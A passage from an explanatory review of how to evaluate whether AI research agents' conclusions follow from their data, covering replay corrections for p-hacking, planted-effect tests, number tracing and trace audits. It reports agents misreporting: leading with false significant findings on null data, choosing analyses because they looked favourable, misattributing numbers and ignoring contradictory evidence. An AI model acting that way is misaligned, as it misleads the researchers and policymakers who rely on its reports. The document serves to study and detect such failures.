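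*Dead Science Walking* gives a formula for the null result gap, taken over the hypotheses in a published literature:

Δ = Pr(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − Pr(the hypothesis is true)

In the worked example from psychology, papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful, and 36% of those hypotheses are true, so Δ = 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Out of 100 such hypotheses, at least 56 would be false but reported as successful.

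An agent that took 92% as its prior probability of an effect would be hard to persuade that there is none. Suppose an experiment's results are five times likelier if there is no effect than if there is one. The results would cut the agent's odds in favour of an effect from 11.5:1 to 2.3:1, so it should still consider an effect 70% likely. An agent that started from 36% would end at 10%. Both agents would have updated correctly on the same results, but they would report opposite conclusions.

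These figures are rough. The 92% is an assumption in the example, and the 36% is the share of 100 psychology studies that replicated, which is an imperfect measure of truth because a replication can miss a real effect. *Dead Science Walking* also estimates a gap of about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. The drug discovery estimate draws on an effort to reproduce 53 landmark studies, which succeeded for 11 of them (21%). A gap of 0.60 therefore implies that about 81% of hypotheses had a positive report, which differs from the figure for psychology. The paper presents all three gaps as orders of magnitude, and these fields were chosen because their replication problems are unusually well documented.

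Some evidence suggests that models have absorbed the imbalance. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the background and puzzle from recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. Scientists rarely propose that two things are unrelated, and every model did so even less often. In the same study, about 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science did not claim that any effect was absent. But a scientist may propose an effect because it seems most worth testing, without expecting to find it. The result suggests a tendency but doesn't show how strongly it affects an agent that has data to examine.

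### Why one rate is not enough

An agent is wrong if it reports an effect in a dataset that has none, or if it misses a planted effect. The evaluator needs many datasets of each kind, because even a sound analysis will sometimes find a chance pattern or miss a small effect.

This example uses the ten paired comparisons from the classifier example, with the same spread of 0.8 points and reference statistic. The table shows how often four hypothetical agents would report an improvement. The figures for the last agent are approximate.

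| Agent | No effect | Gain of 0.3 points | Gain of 0.6 points | Gain of 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "improves" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never says "improves" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Says "improves" in 80% of runs, at random | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follows the reference statistic | 2.5% | 19% | 56% | 99% |

The first agent would get a perfect score on a test with only planted effects, and the second on a test with only null datasets, even though neither looks at the data. An agent that ignores its data must report effects at the same rate whether or not they exist, so its row in the table is flat. Only the reporting rate in the last row rises with the size of the effect.

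When the true gain is 0.6 points, the reference statistic computed from ten pairs shows an improvement in only about 56% of runs. An agent that reports an improvement in every run is claiming more than its data support, even though the improvement is real.

To test whether a prior affects the agent's conclusions, the evaluator should give it the same null data for a technique it expects to work and for an unfamiliar one. More false positives for the familiar technique would suggest that the prior has an effect. The evaluator can also plant a loss where the agent expects a gain. This resembles the reversals of real effects described earlier, except that the evaluator also chooses the size of the effect.

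### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 randomised trials of an invented employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers asked each agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and told it to explore the data as it saw fit and to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

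The agents reported p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, and by convention a result is significant at 0.05 or below. An analysis fixed in advance should therefore be significant in about 5% of datasets with no effect. The four agents led with a significant result in 54% to 98% of these datasets.

| Agent | Led with a significant result | Tests it said it had run (median) | Of those leads, opening said the result fails | All runs with a significant lead and no such statement |
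|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 18% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 54% | 25% |

The last column follows from the others, and it changes how the Claude models' results should be read. In more than half of their significant reports, the Claude models stated in the opening that the finding did not survive a correction for the number of tests, or that it was consistent with chance, so a reader would not come away believing in an effect. The prompt also asked for a finding, which made it awkward to report that there was none, much as the multiple-choice format did for Zhang and Li's agents. Even so, Luna led with a false finding and no such disclaimer in almost every run.

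Searching through many tests for a significant result explains these rates much better than a prior that programmes work. The prior alone could not produce them. If an agent always reported that the programme raised employment after twelve months, because it remembered that such programmes do, its p-value would still come from the data and would be significant in only about 5% of null datasets, unless the agent made it up. With 18 independent outcomes, an agent that searched would find at least one significant result in 60% of null datasets, and with 90 independent tests in 99%. Real tests on one dataset overlap, so these figures are too high, but subgroups and control variables give an agent many more tests to try.

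A rerun on new data confirms that the problem was Luna choosing each analysis after seeing its result. Gunsilius and colleagues took analyses that Luna had chosen in later simulations and ran the saved code on new datasets with no effect. The results were significant in 4.1% to 5.9% of these datasets, about the rate expected by chance, so the individual analyses were sound.

So these conclusions did depend on the data, but in the wrong way. With a different null dataset, Luna would have reported a different finding, perhaps about debt among parents instead of distress among women. It almost always reported some effect, although the right conclusion was "no effect" each time.

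An agent can also search for an analysis that supports a conclusion someone has asked for. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no link. The first reported p = 0.0006 and the second p = 0.855, but their estimates are compatible. For an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, the first agent estimated a drop of 0.045 points on the depression scale, and the second agent's 95% interval ran from a drop of 0.05 to a rise of 0.06. The second agent had found a less precise analysis and presented its uncertainty as an absence of effect. An evaluator should therefore compare estimates and intervals as well as verdicts.

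### Replaying the agent on parts of the data

An evaluator can rerun the agent's analysis on a fresh dataset when the data is simulated, but with real data there is usually only one dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore developed a method that reruns the agent on parts of that dataset to estimate how much more likely the agent is to choose its analysis when that analysis happens to look good.

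1. Run the agent once on the full data. It reports an analysis with a p-value, *u*, saves the code for that analysis alone, and states which statistical model and null hypothesis it used.
2. Draw many random subsamples, each much smaller than the full dataset. No person or restaurant may appear twice in a subsample, because an agent could notice duplicates and react to them.
3. Run the saved code on every subsample. Put those where the p-value is *u* or lower in a favourable group and the rest in an unfavourable group. This step is cheap because it doesn't involve the agent.
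4. Start the agent afresh on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt. Record how often it chooses the same analysis as in the first run. Call the rates *a*₁ for the favourable group and *a*₀ for the unfavourable one.
5. Correct the p-value:

p_corrected = *u a*₁ / (*u a*₁ + (1 − *u*) *a*₀)

The formula is Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, a sound analysis fixed in advance gives a p-value of *u* or lower with probability *u*. The formula converts this into the probability of such a p-value given that the agent chose the analysis, which is the corrected p-value. Dividing the corrected p-value by *u* gives the selection multiplier, λ. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

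Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to a well-known dataset on the minimum wage. In 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, and the economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after. The researchers asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with p = 0.0252. On subsamples of 150 restaurants, it chose the same analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable cases (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%). Then

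p_corrected = 0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.0719) = 0.043

and λ is 1.72. The estimate comes from a limited number of reruns, so the researchers also calculate an upper bound and count a finding as significant only if that bound is below 0.05. Here it was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed.

In another application, an agent called Luna worked for a fictional pro-immigration think tank and found that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed. Luna was 2.42 times more likely to choose this analysis when the result looked favourable, although it described the comparison of outcomes in its log as a "breadth check". The correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the result remained significant.

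Agents often try to correct for their own searching by counting the tests they ran. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while replaying the agent gave 0.053. The count depends on the path the search took. On subsamples of the same data, Sol reported between 6 and 194 tests, and at least a quarter of its reruns chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. Correcting for those 26 tests therefore eliminated the finding without accounting for every analysis Sol might have reported.

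### What happens when there is something to find

Gunsilius and colleagues planted real effects in the employment trials, because a method that rejected every finding would also remove all the false ones. The programme raised employment after twelve months by 6.2 percentage points in one set of simulations and by 9.6 in another. They chose these sizes so that a test fixed in advance would detect the smaller effect about 80% of the time and the larger one about 99% of the time.

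| Share of datasets with a significant result | No effect | 6.2 points | 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna's own p-value | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Luna's chosen analysis, run on new data | 4.1–5.9% | 67.9% | 98.0% |
| Test fixed in advance | 5% by design | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| Replay method, 240 reruns | 2.0% | 49.5% | 87.9% |

The rates based on Luna's own p-values barely change across the row, as with the agents that never look at their data. These rates alone can't distinguish a thorough search from a fixed habit of reporting an effect, but the choice of effect can. Luna chose an outcome that the programme really affected in 87 of 99 datasets with the smaller effect and 98 of 99 with the larger one. These outcomes included employment as well as hours, earnings and enrolment in training, which the rise in employment also affected. Employment is an obvious outcome to report for an employment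 programme, so an evaluator would need the same count from null datasets before attributing all of this to the data.

The replay method recovers a row that rises with the effect, but it misses about half of the smaller effects. Some misses occur because Luna chose an outcome without a real effect, but excluding those cases raises detection only from 49.5% to 56.3%. Many of the remaining misses are due to the small number of reruns. On null data, Luna chose its original analysis again in only 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of unfavourable ones, so the estimate of λ is very uncertain. Increasing the reruns to 640 per analysis brought the false positive rate to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%.

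The replay method also worked on data from three published studies, on workplace wellness, financial advice for mothers and ethical shopping. The researchers reshuffled who had received the treatment in two of the studies and invented a treatment for the third, so the datasets contained no real treatment effect. Luna reported a significant result in 97% of the 102 datasets, and the replay method accepted one in 5.9%.

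### What the replay method takes for granted

The guarantee behind the corrected p-value holds for large samples and many reruns, and it rests on five assumptions.

- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, that the evaluator can sample. Time series and maps, where neighbouring points are related, are outside the method's scope.
- The agent's code does what the agent says, and the agent correctly describes its analysis and recognises when two analyses match.
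- The p-value of the chosen analysis would be sound if someone had fixed that analysis in advance.
- The agent's preference for favourable results on subsamples is at least as strong as on the full data.
- The agent has a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again.

The second assumption, which the researchers call "trust your agent", is awkward in an evaluation, because evaluations often test whether the agent can be trusted. They partly relaxed it for the minimum-wage data by having a stronger model check Luna's matches. The fourth assumption may fail when the agent notices a modest effect in one outcome with 2,000 participants but the effect disappears with 200. More reruns would not fix this, since they would only estimate the wrong preference more precisely. Open-ended prompts make the last assumption harder to meet. In 19 of the 99 null trials, none of the 640 reruns chose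 the original analysis, and the researchers treated those findings as not significant.

The method also doesn't cover cases where a researcher reads the first results and then asks the agent to try something else, because the prompt must be fixed before anyone sees the data.

Reruns are the main expense. The simulations used 240 to 640 reruns per analysis, and the minimum-wage study used about 3,000. Miao and colleagues report that one run of a similar agent cost $1.68. At that price, 240 reruns would cost about $400 and 3,000 would cost about $5,000, though prices vary by model and task. Those amounts are reasonable for a finding that will affect policy, but too high for a routine check.

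An agent can also pass the replay test by relying on memory. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis in 90.2% of favourable subsamples and 90.4% of unfavourable ones, so λ was 1.00. It nearly always declined to look for the most compelling result, as one would want. But it also named Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions, and an agent that copied a remembered analysis every time would get the same λ. When the data were disguised, λ was 1.01, but Sonnet still named the economists in 11% of sessions. A λ of 1 means that the results did not influence the choice of analysis. It doesn't show whether the agent would have changed its conclusion if that analysis had given a different answer, which a reversal would test.

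### Changing the analysis instead of the data

Miao and colleagues approach selective reporting from the other side. They keep the data fixed and use many agents to map the analyses that someone could reasonably have run, a procedure they call the agentic bootstrap. In their study of immigration and support for the welfare state, they added agents with neutral beliefs to the two opposing groups and logged every analysis the agents tried. After a review for serious errors, 4,392 remained. The m-value of a reported result is then

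m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result at or below it, share at or above it)

A result with an m-value of 0.03 is as extreme as the most extreme 3% of the analyses. When Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for human research teams' analyses of the same question, 13.5% were below 0.05. Among the statistically significant results, the share was 40%, which suggests that many teams had reported results near the extremes of what the data could produce.

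The map cost about $100 and can be used for every claim on the same question, whereas the replay method needs new reruns for each analysis. But an m-value does not measure the evidence for an effect. If all reasonable analyses but one share a bias, the biased results look typical and the one that avoids the bias looks extreme. The m-value also depends on which agents are in the crowd. Adding agents with extreme anti-immigration beliefs would make extreme anti-immigration results look more ordinary, even with the same data.

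The two methods can give different answers about the same finding. Gunsilius and colleagues used 811 analyses from 60 agents to calculate an m-value of 0.23 for Luna's result on support for the unemployed. That made the result unremarkable, but the replay method gave clear evidence that Luna had favoured that analysis when it looked good. Both can be true because Luna had chosen the clearest of six negative estimates, and negative estimates were common in this data.

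Newer models may also make the map harder to draw. In Miao and colleagues' study, the gap between the two sides' average estimates was 0.020 on the real data and still 0.008 on a null dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment on the real data after correcting a file that assigned some respondents to the wrong country. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original study, the two sides again reported opposing results, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its assigned belief. If the beliefs no longer spread the agents out, the map could become too narrow, making ordinary results look extreme.

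Resistance to an assigned belief evidently doesn't carry over to other kinds of pressure. Luna ignored the assigned beliefs, but when someone asked for a compelling finding, it led with a false one in 98% of null trials. An evaluator who tested only one of these prompts would have misjudged the model.

### How often agents run controls themselves

A careful agent could build its own null dataset. In the classifier example, it could randomly swap the "with" and "without" labels within each of the ten pairs, recompute the average difference, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled labels often gave a difference as large as the real one, the agent should not claim an improvement. This takes a few lines of code and no further training runs.

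Agents seem to run this kind of check rarely. *TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents the data from 40 published studies with a neutral research goal and scored the evidence for each claim the agents made. The agents earned 11% to 16% of the available points for controls, which covered simple baselines, data with no signal, competing explanations, and checks for confounding and artefacts. They earned 78% to 81% for keeping a traceable record from data to claim, so the low score for controls does not reflect a general failure to do the work.

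One task uses data on how long electrons take to leave a molecule after light hits it. The curves contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical resonance but could be artefacts of the method used to draw a smooth curve between the data points. Trying a second method would help to tell these apart, and an agent that skips this control could report an artefact as a discovery.

The percentages are shares of points, not of runs that included a control, and an agent can earn partial credit. All four agents used the same mid-range model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning turned off, and attempted each task once. One language model did the scoring, and the researchers have not yet checked it against human experts. Stronger models may well do better. The Claude agents that warned readers about chance findings had at least considered the problem, but they still put the finding first.

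### A planted signal in physics

Physicists have used planted effects to test one another. On 16 September 2010, a few researchers working with the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate gravitational waves from two collapsed stars spiralling together. Their colleagues found the signal and called it the Big Dog, because it seemed to come from the direction of Canis Major. They estimated that noise would imitate such a signal less than once in 7,000 years. After months of checks, they had a paper ready to announce the discovery. They learned that the signal was planted when the collaborations opened a sealed envelope in March 2011.

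Everyone had known that such an injection was possible, but only those few knew whether and when it had happened. An announced injection would have tested the instruments and the software. Keeping it secret also tested the researchers' judgement, including which checks they demanded, when they stopped looking for faults and how strongly they worded the claim. They could not skip steps, because the signal might be real, and they had reason not to let their hope for a discovery persuade them, because it might be planted. The envelope could also have been empty. Researchers who know that a signal is there can search until they find it, so an evaluator also needs null datasets that the agent cannot tell apart from those with a planted effect.

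Researchers also need to hide from the agent that the data were changed and where they came from. In early experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues altered the data but didn't update the sample size in the documentation. Agents noticed the mismatch and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers began updating every such number. For the three published studies, they also renamed the variables, changed the years and removed anything that could identify the source. They then searched the logs of 24,542 sessions for the studies' titles and authors and found no mention of either.

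LIGO's practice suggests a step that these simulations did not include. A laboratory could occasionally plant effects in an agent's ordinary work, mixed with tasks that have none, and keep a sealed record of which were which. It would open the record only after the agent submits its final report, and before anyone acts on the findings.

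## What the agent's logs and stated reasoning can show

The tests described so far need a second run on altered data, which is often impossible. The cell culture may be gone, the compute budget may be spent, or the study may have come from another laboratory whose agent the evaluator can't restart. The evaluator then has only the report, the trace and the files the agent wrote. One run can't establish that a conclusion depended on the evidence, but its record can show that a claim lacks the support cited for it in the report. An evaluator can look for the result behind each claim, check what the agent did with results that went against its hypothesis, and see whether that hypothesis ever changed.

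### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that most unsupported numbers in agents' papers are real but describe something else. The study used a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. The benchmark's release includes the files the agents left behind. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 as settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 had the right source, 47 came from the wrong experiment, metric or run, and 6 appeared nowhere in the files. After reweighting to represent all the numbers in those papers, 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than missing from the files.

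One paper gave 0.9992 as the fidelity of its proposed method, but that was the baseline's score. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57 for the number of gates in a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in its files was the time in seconds that one step took.

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for the reported number, but this misses these errors because the number does appear in the files. The check accepted 87% of the unsupported claims in one sample and 95% in the other. An agent's files contain so many numbers that even a wrong one usually matches one of them. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported values, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry.

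Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares words. It takes the content words around the number in the paper, *C*, and the words in the label and file path of each matching entry, *E*, and scores the overlap:

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

If the sentence has six content words, the entry has five, and four are in both, the union has seven and the score is 4/√42, or 0.62. The checker certifies a number if its best entry scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than the best entry for each of up to ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with the last digits moved slightly up or down. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry labelled as half-chain entropy in bits, scored 0.38 and passed. Another reported result, 0.1000, matched 24 entries, but the best was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

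The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide and the three best matches for each number, and asked it for a verdict.

| Method, on the 211 labelled numbers | Accepts correctly sourced numbers | Accepts unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as verifier | 95% | 36% |
| Word-matching checker | 49% | 13% |

The sample contained extra numbers that the checker had certified. In whole papers, the checker certifies a smaller share of the correctly sourced numbers, about a third. Most of the numbers it failed to certify were sound (57% in one sample and 72% in the other), so a person should review any number that fails the check. The two methods work well together. On claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were correctly sourced.

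Across 99 of the benchmark's papers, the checker certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from the two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. The benchmark's own judge gave one of those seven, which ran Opus 5.5, nearly the same integrity score as the OpenAI agent with 63% certified. The judge applied only two or three traceability criteria per paper, so it may have checked headline numbers that were right and missed many untraceable ones.

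A misattributed number is more informative than a correctly traced one, because a correct trace doesn't show whether the conclusion followed from the number. Suppose the +0.6 in the classifier example is a difference in training accuracy, but the report presents it as a difference in test accuracy. The agent's "yes, modestly" then lacks the support the report cites, whether or not the technique works.

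### What logs add to a finished paper

Reviewers usually see only the paper, which makes some faults harder to detect. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model audit the output of automated research systems for four faults: picking easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the experiments that came out well. The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well.

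The paper alone isn't enough to detect selective reporting. Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that no model could know from training. In the task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. Each system uses an internal score to decide which experiments to report. In both systems, that score could draw on test-set results, and it favoured experiments that did well on the test set even when their training or validation results were weak. Readers of the finished paper see one good result, because the experiments that weren't selected appear only in the log. Both systems also sometimes generated their own data or used only part of the supplied data without mentioning it in the paper.

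An audit also needs records that are complete enough to decide each claim. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted claims into supported, mismatched and unverifiable. They checked the links from cited source to idea, from idea to the code that ran, and from experiment to conclusion. Their counts for three existing systems add up to 344 checks, of which 14 found a mismatch and 172 were inconclusive. For XCIENTIST, which they built to keep these links, 3 of 362 checks found a mismatch and 26 were inconclusive.

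Most of the improvement therefore came from having records that made a verdict possible. Mismatches were also rarer among the checks that reached a verdict (3 of 336 against 14 of 172), but the developers audited their own system, and the two systems made different claims.

### Results that the agent left unused

Tracing starts from what the agent reported, so it can't reveal contrary results that the agent saw and ignored. To find those, the evaluator has to follow each result forward through the trace. Ríos-García and colleagues did this in April 2026. They collected more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, ranging from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution, and analysed a subset of the traces step by step (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

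The annotation turns each trace into a graph.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labels what each message does. It may state a hypothesis, run a test, interpret a result, commit to an answer or submit one. Every tool output counts as evidence. Each label needs a supporting quotation.
2. In a second pass, the model draws arrows between the labelled items. A hypothesis leads to the test that addresses it, and the test leads to its evidence. Evidence can inform or contradict a hypothesis, and an old hypothesis can lead to a revised one.
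3. A program searches the finished graph for fixed patterns. Evidence counts as ignored if no arrow leads from it to any later interpretation, hypothesis or commitment. A revision after refutation needs evidence followed by an arrow from the old hypothesis to a new one.

Suppose the agent in the classifier example also trains a pair of models at a high learning rate and finds that the technique lowers accuracy by 1.2 points. If it then starts writing its report without mentioning this result, the result has no outgoing arrow.

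The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of traces, and in 53% they stated a hypothesis that they never tested. In 26%, they revised a hypothesis after it was refuted. Only 7% of traces included several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

In some cases, agents had little excuse for disregarding evidence they had gathered. One agent, trying to identify a molecule from its spectra, retrieved a list of 20 candidate structures that included the right one, then guessed at structures one by one without consulting the list. Another agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then blamed the mismatch on the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester.

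The headline percentages are harder to interpret than the cases. The results for each model show why.

| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores at least one result | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revises a hypothesis after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Leaves a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Never revises a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

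Claude ignored evidence in the most traces and also revised its hypotheses most often. It performed best of the three models and tended to make the most tool calls, which gave it more results to overlook. An agent with a 5% chance of overlooking each result would overlook at least one in 23% of traces with five results and in 68% of traces with 22. Every tool output counts as evidence, so ignored evidence can include results that hardly matter, such as a message confirming that a file was saved. This may be why the rate of ignored evidence was higher in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%).

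The 26% is a share of all traces, including those where nothing contradicted the agent's first idea and it had no reason to revise. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output, as Science News reports. The second and third rows of the table give a fairer comparison. Claude revised after refutation in more traces than it left a contradiction unresolved, although both can happen in one trace. Even these figures need caution, because the paper's appendix gives revision rates of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, which don't match its table.

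Having a model do the labelling adds a bias that the validation could easily miss. The model was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and evidence counts as ignored when an arrow is missing, so the labels could make ignored evidence look more common than it is. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7% of the annotations. But they seem to have judged the labels and arrows the model produced, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the arrows it left out. To find out how many it missed, someone would have to search for uses of the "ignored" results.

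GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current agents. The most important limit is that an agent built on any model may ignore one result and still base its conclusion on the others. The agent that forgot its list of candidates was still comparing its guesses with the measured spectra, so a different spectrum might well have changed its answer.

### Claims that the agent's own data contradict

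Some claims fail a stricter check, because the data that refute them are in the same run. Eulig looked for such cases in 28 episodes with the simulated light detector described earlier, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and four each with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by when their light arrives. In seven episodes, four with Claude and three with Gemini, the agent's result held up on recomputation but its explanation or general claim conflicted with its own data. Eulig calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism". (Eulig's conference abstract counts four Gemini episodes. The full paper classes a fourth as an ordinary failure because its result did not hold up either.)

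The simplest case is a claim that is too general. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that arrival times are more spread out for electrons than for muons at every distance. In its table, this was true at 10 metres, where the spread was 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons. But muons had the larger spread at 20 metres, with 10.25 nanoseconds against 9.10 for electrons, and also at 25 metres.

Three of the Claude agents independently made a subtler mistake. They measured the share of photons that arrive in the first 20% to 25% of an event's own duration. At 10 metres this averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that a larger share of the electrons' light arrives at the leading edge. But electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so they are more likely to include a very late one. If all the light in an event arrives within 10 nanoseconds,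 the first quarter lasts 2.5 nanoseconds and catches only some of it. Adding a single photon at 100 nanoseconds stretches the first quarter to 25 nanoseconds, which catches almost everything. When Eulig recomputed the share for the same events with a fixed window of one nanosecond, it was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, the opposite of what the agents had claimed.

These agents did use their data. The difference they reported at 10 metres was real, and all three limited the range over which they said the measure works. But they never checked their explanation, which is a separate claim, against the data. It may have come from textbook physics, since electrons do produce a compact shower of particles.

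An evaluator can test an agent's explanation without rerunning the agent. Eulig's method is to use the explanation to predict which group should score higher at a setting the agent did not use as support, and then look up the data for that setting or run one more simulation. If the agent in the classifier example says the technique works by preventing overfitting, the gain should be larger with less training data. If the log contains pairs trained on a small dataset and they show no gain, that is evidence against the explanation, even though the +0.6 result still holds.

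This check flagged four of the seven cases. To catch the other three, Eulig had to recompute a measure already known to be sound, which an evaluator won't have for a new problem. Eulig also classified the episodes alone and devised both checks afterward. The study shows that such failures exist in two families of models but doesn't estimate how common they are. An explanation that passes may still be wrong, since the next setting could contradict it.

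### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Checking a trace for evidence the agent ignored or contradicted assumes that the written reasoning helped produce the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares a reasoning model to a person whose fitness trainer asks for ten crunches over the phone. The person can make the right noises without doing any. Science News reports that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still give right answers, and that a model can reason correctly and then give a wrong answer.

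One way to test the connection is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, did this in January with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent answers a question step by step. A model then rewrites the first step to contradict the original, and the agent continues from the altered step to a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is

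φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

where *a* is the original answer, *a*\* is the new one and *S* is their similarity. If the step was altered substantially and the answers are still nearly the same, the run counts as a violation.

| Type of question | Mean faithfulness φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one run, the first reasoning step was altered to say that humans do not cause global warming, but the final answer still had a similarity of 0.97 to the original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that the model's answers largely come from what it learned in training, not from its written reasoning.

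The results allow another reading. Khanzadeh also notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. That correction is part of the written reasoning too, and may have led to the answer. The difference between subjects fits both readings. A model that knows the facts about the climate can either skip the reasoning or repair it, but in a calculation it may need the altered step to continue. The amount of data is also unclear, because the paper describes 500 queries in its set-up and 30 audited traces in its discussion.

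Ríos-García and colleagues found a much stronger effect of earlier reasoning in research tasks. They started new runs with most of a failed run in the agent's history, including its reasoning and tool calls, and re-ran the tool calls so that the outputs were real. In spectroscopy and ion identification, success fell to 12% or less on tasks chosen because agents normally solved them 20% to 80% of the time. The agents apparently took the flawed reasoning as their own and continued from it. Part of the drop in the ion task may have another cause, since the failed steps could also have used up some of the limited sample.

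Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. Khanzadeh altered one early step on questions that a model can mostly answer from memory. The research agents inherited many wrong steps on problems with unfamiliar answers and had little of the run left in which to recover.

Suppose the evaluator leaves the ten accuracy differences in place but changes the research agent's note from "the mean is +0.6" to "the mean is −0.6". A careful agent would go back to the file, notice the error and still answer "yes, modestly". Khanzadeh's score would count that as a violation, although the answer came from the data. Changing the note tests whether the agent relies on its written reasoning. To test whether it relies on the evidence, an evaluator should change the accuracies, as in the single-result replacement described earlier.

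### Recording each change of belief

Most agents leave their beliefs scattered through pages of text, which makes all of these checks laborious. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, published in July 2026, proposes a more orderly record called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with the probability that it is true. The agent can later change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, and it can't overwrite anything already in the registry. If the evidence is a calculation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that it was adequate. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or below.

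The researchers tried it on questions about which crystal structures a fixed machine-learned model of atomic forces favors, and why. The agent's probability for one hypothesis, a plausible mechanism from textbook chemistry, fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The odds therefore fell from 1:1 to about 1:6, which by Bayes' rule means the agent treated the attached results as about six times more likely if the hypothesis was false than if it was true. An evaluator can check whether those results justify that ratio, which an ordinary log would not provide.

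It is much less clear that the registry makes the agent's beliefs depend more on evidence. The agent chooses the starting probability, certifies its own results and chooses the new probability, and no calculation connects them. An agent that has already settled on a conclusion could enter a convincing sequence of probabilities.

The main comparison doesn't settle this. The planning-style agent from the first section worked without the registry and showed no belief updates, while the agent with the registry made regular updates. But the registry automatically records an update whenever attached evidence changes a probability, whereas the other agent would have had to describe the change in its text. The contrast is therefore partly due to how each agent could record updates. The final probabilities of supported and refuted hypotheses were also cleanly separated, but the thresholds of 0.8 and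 0.2 guarantee that.

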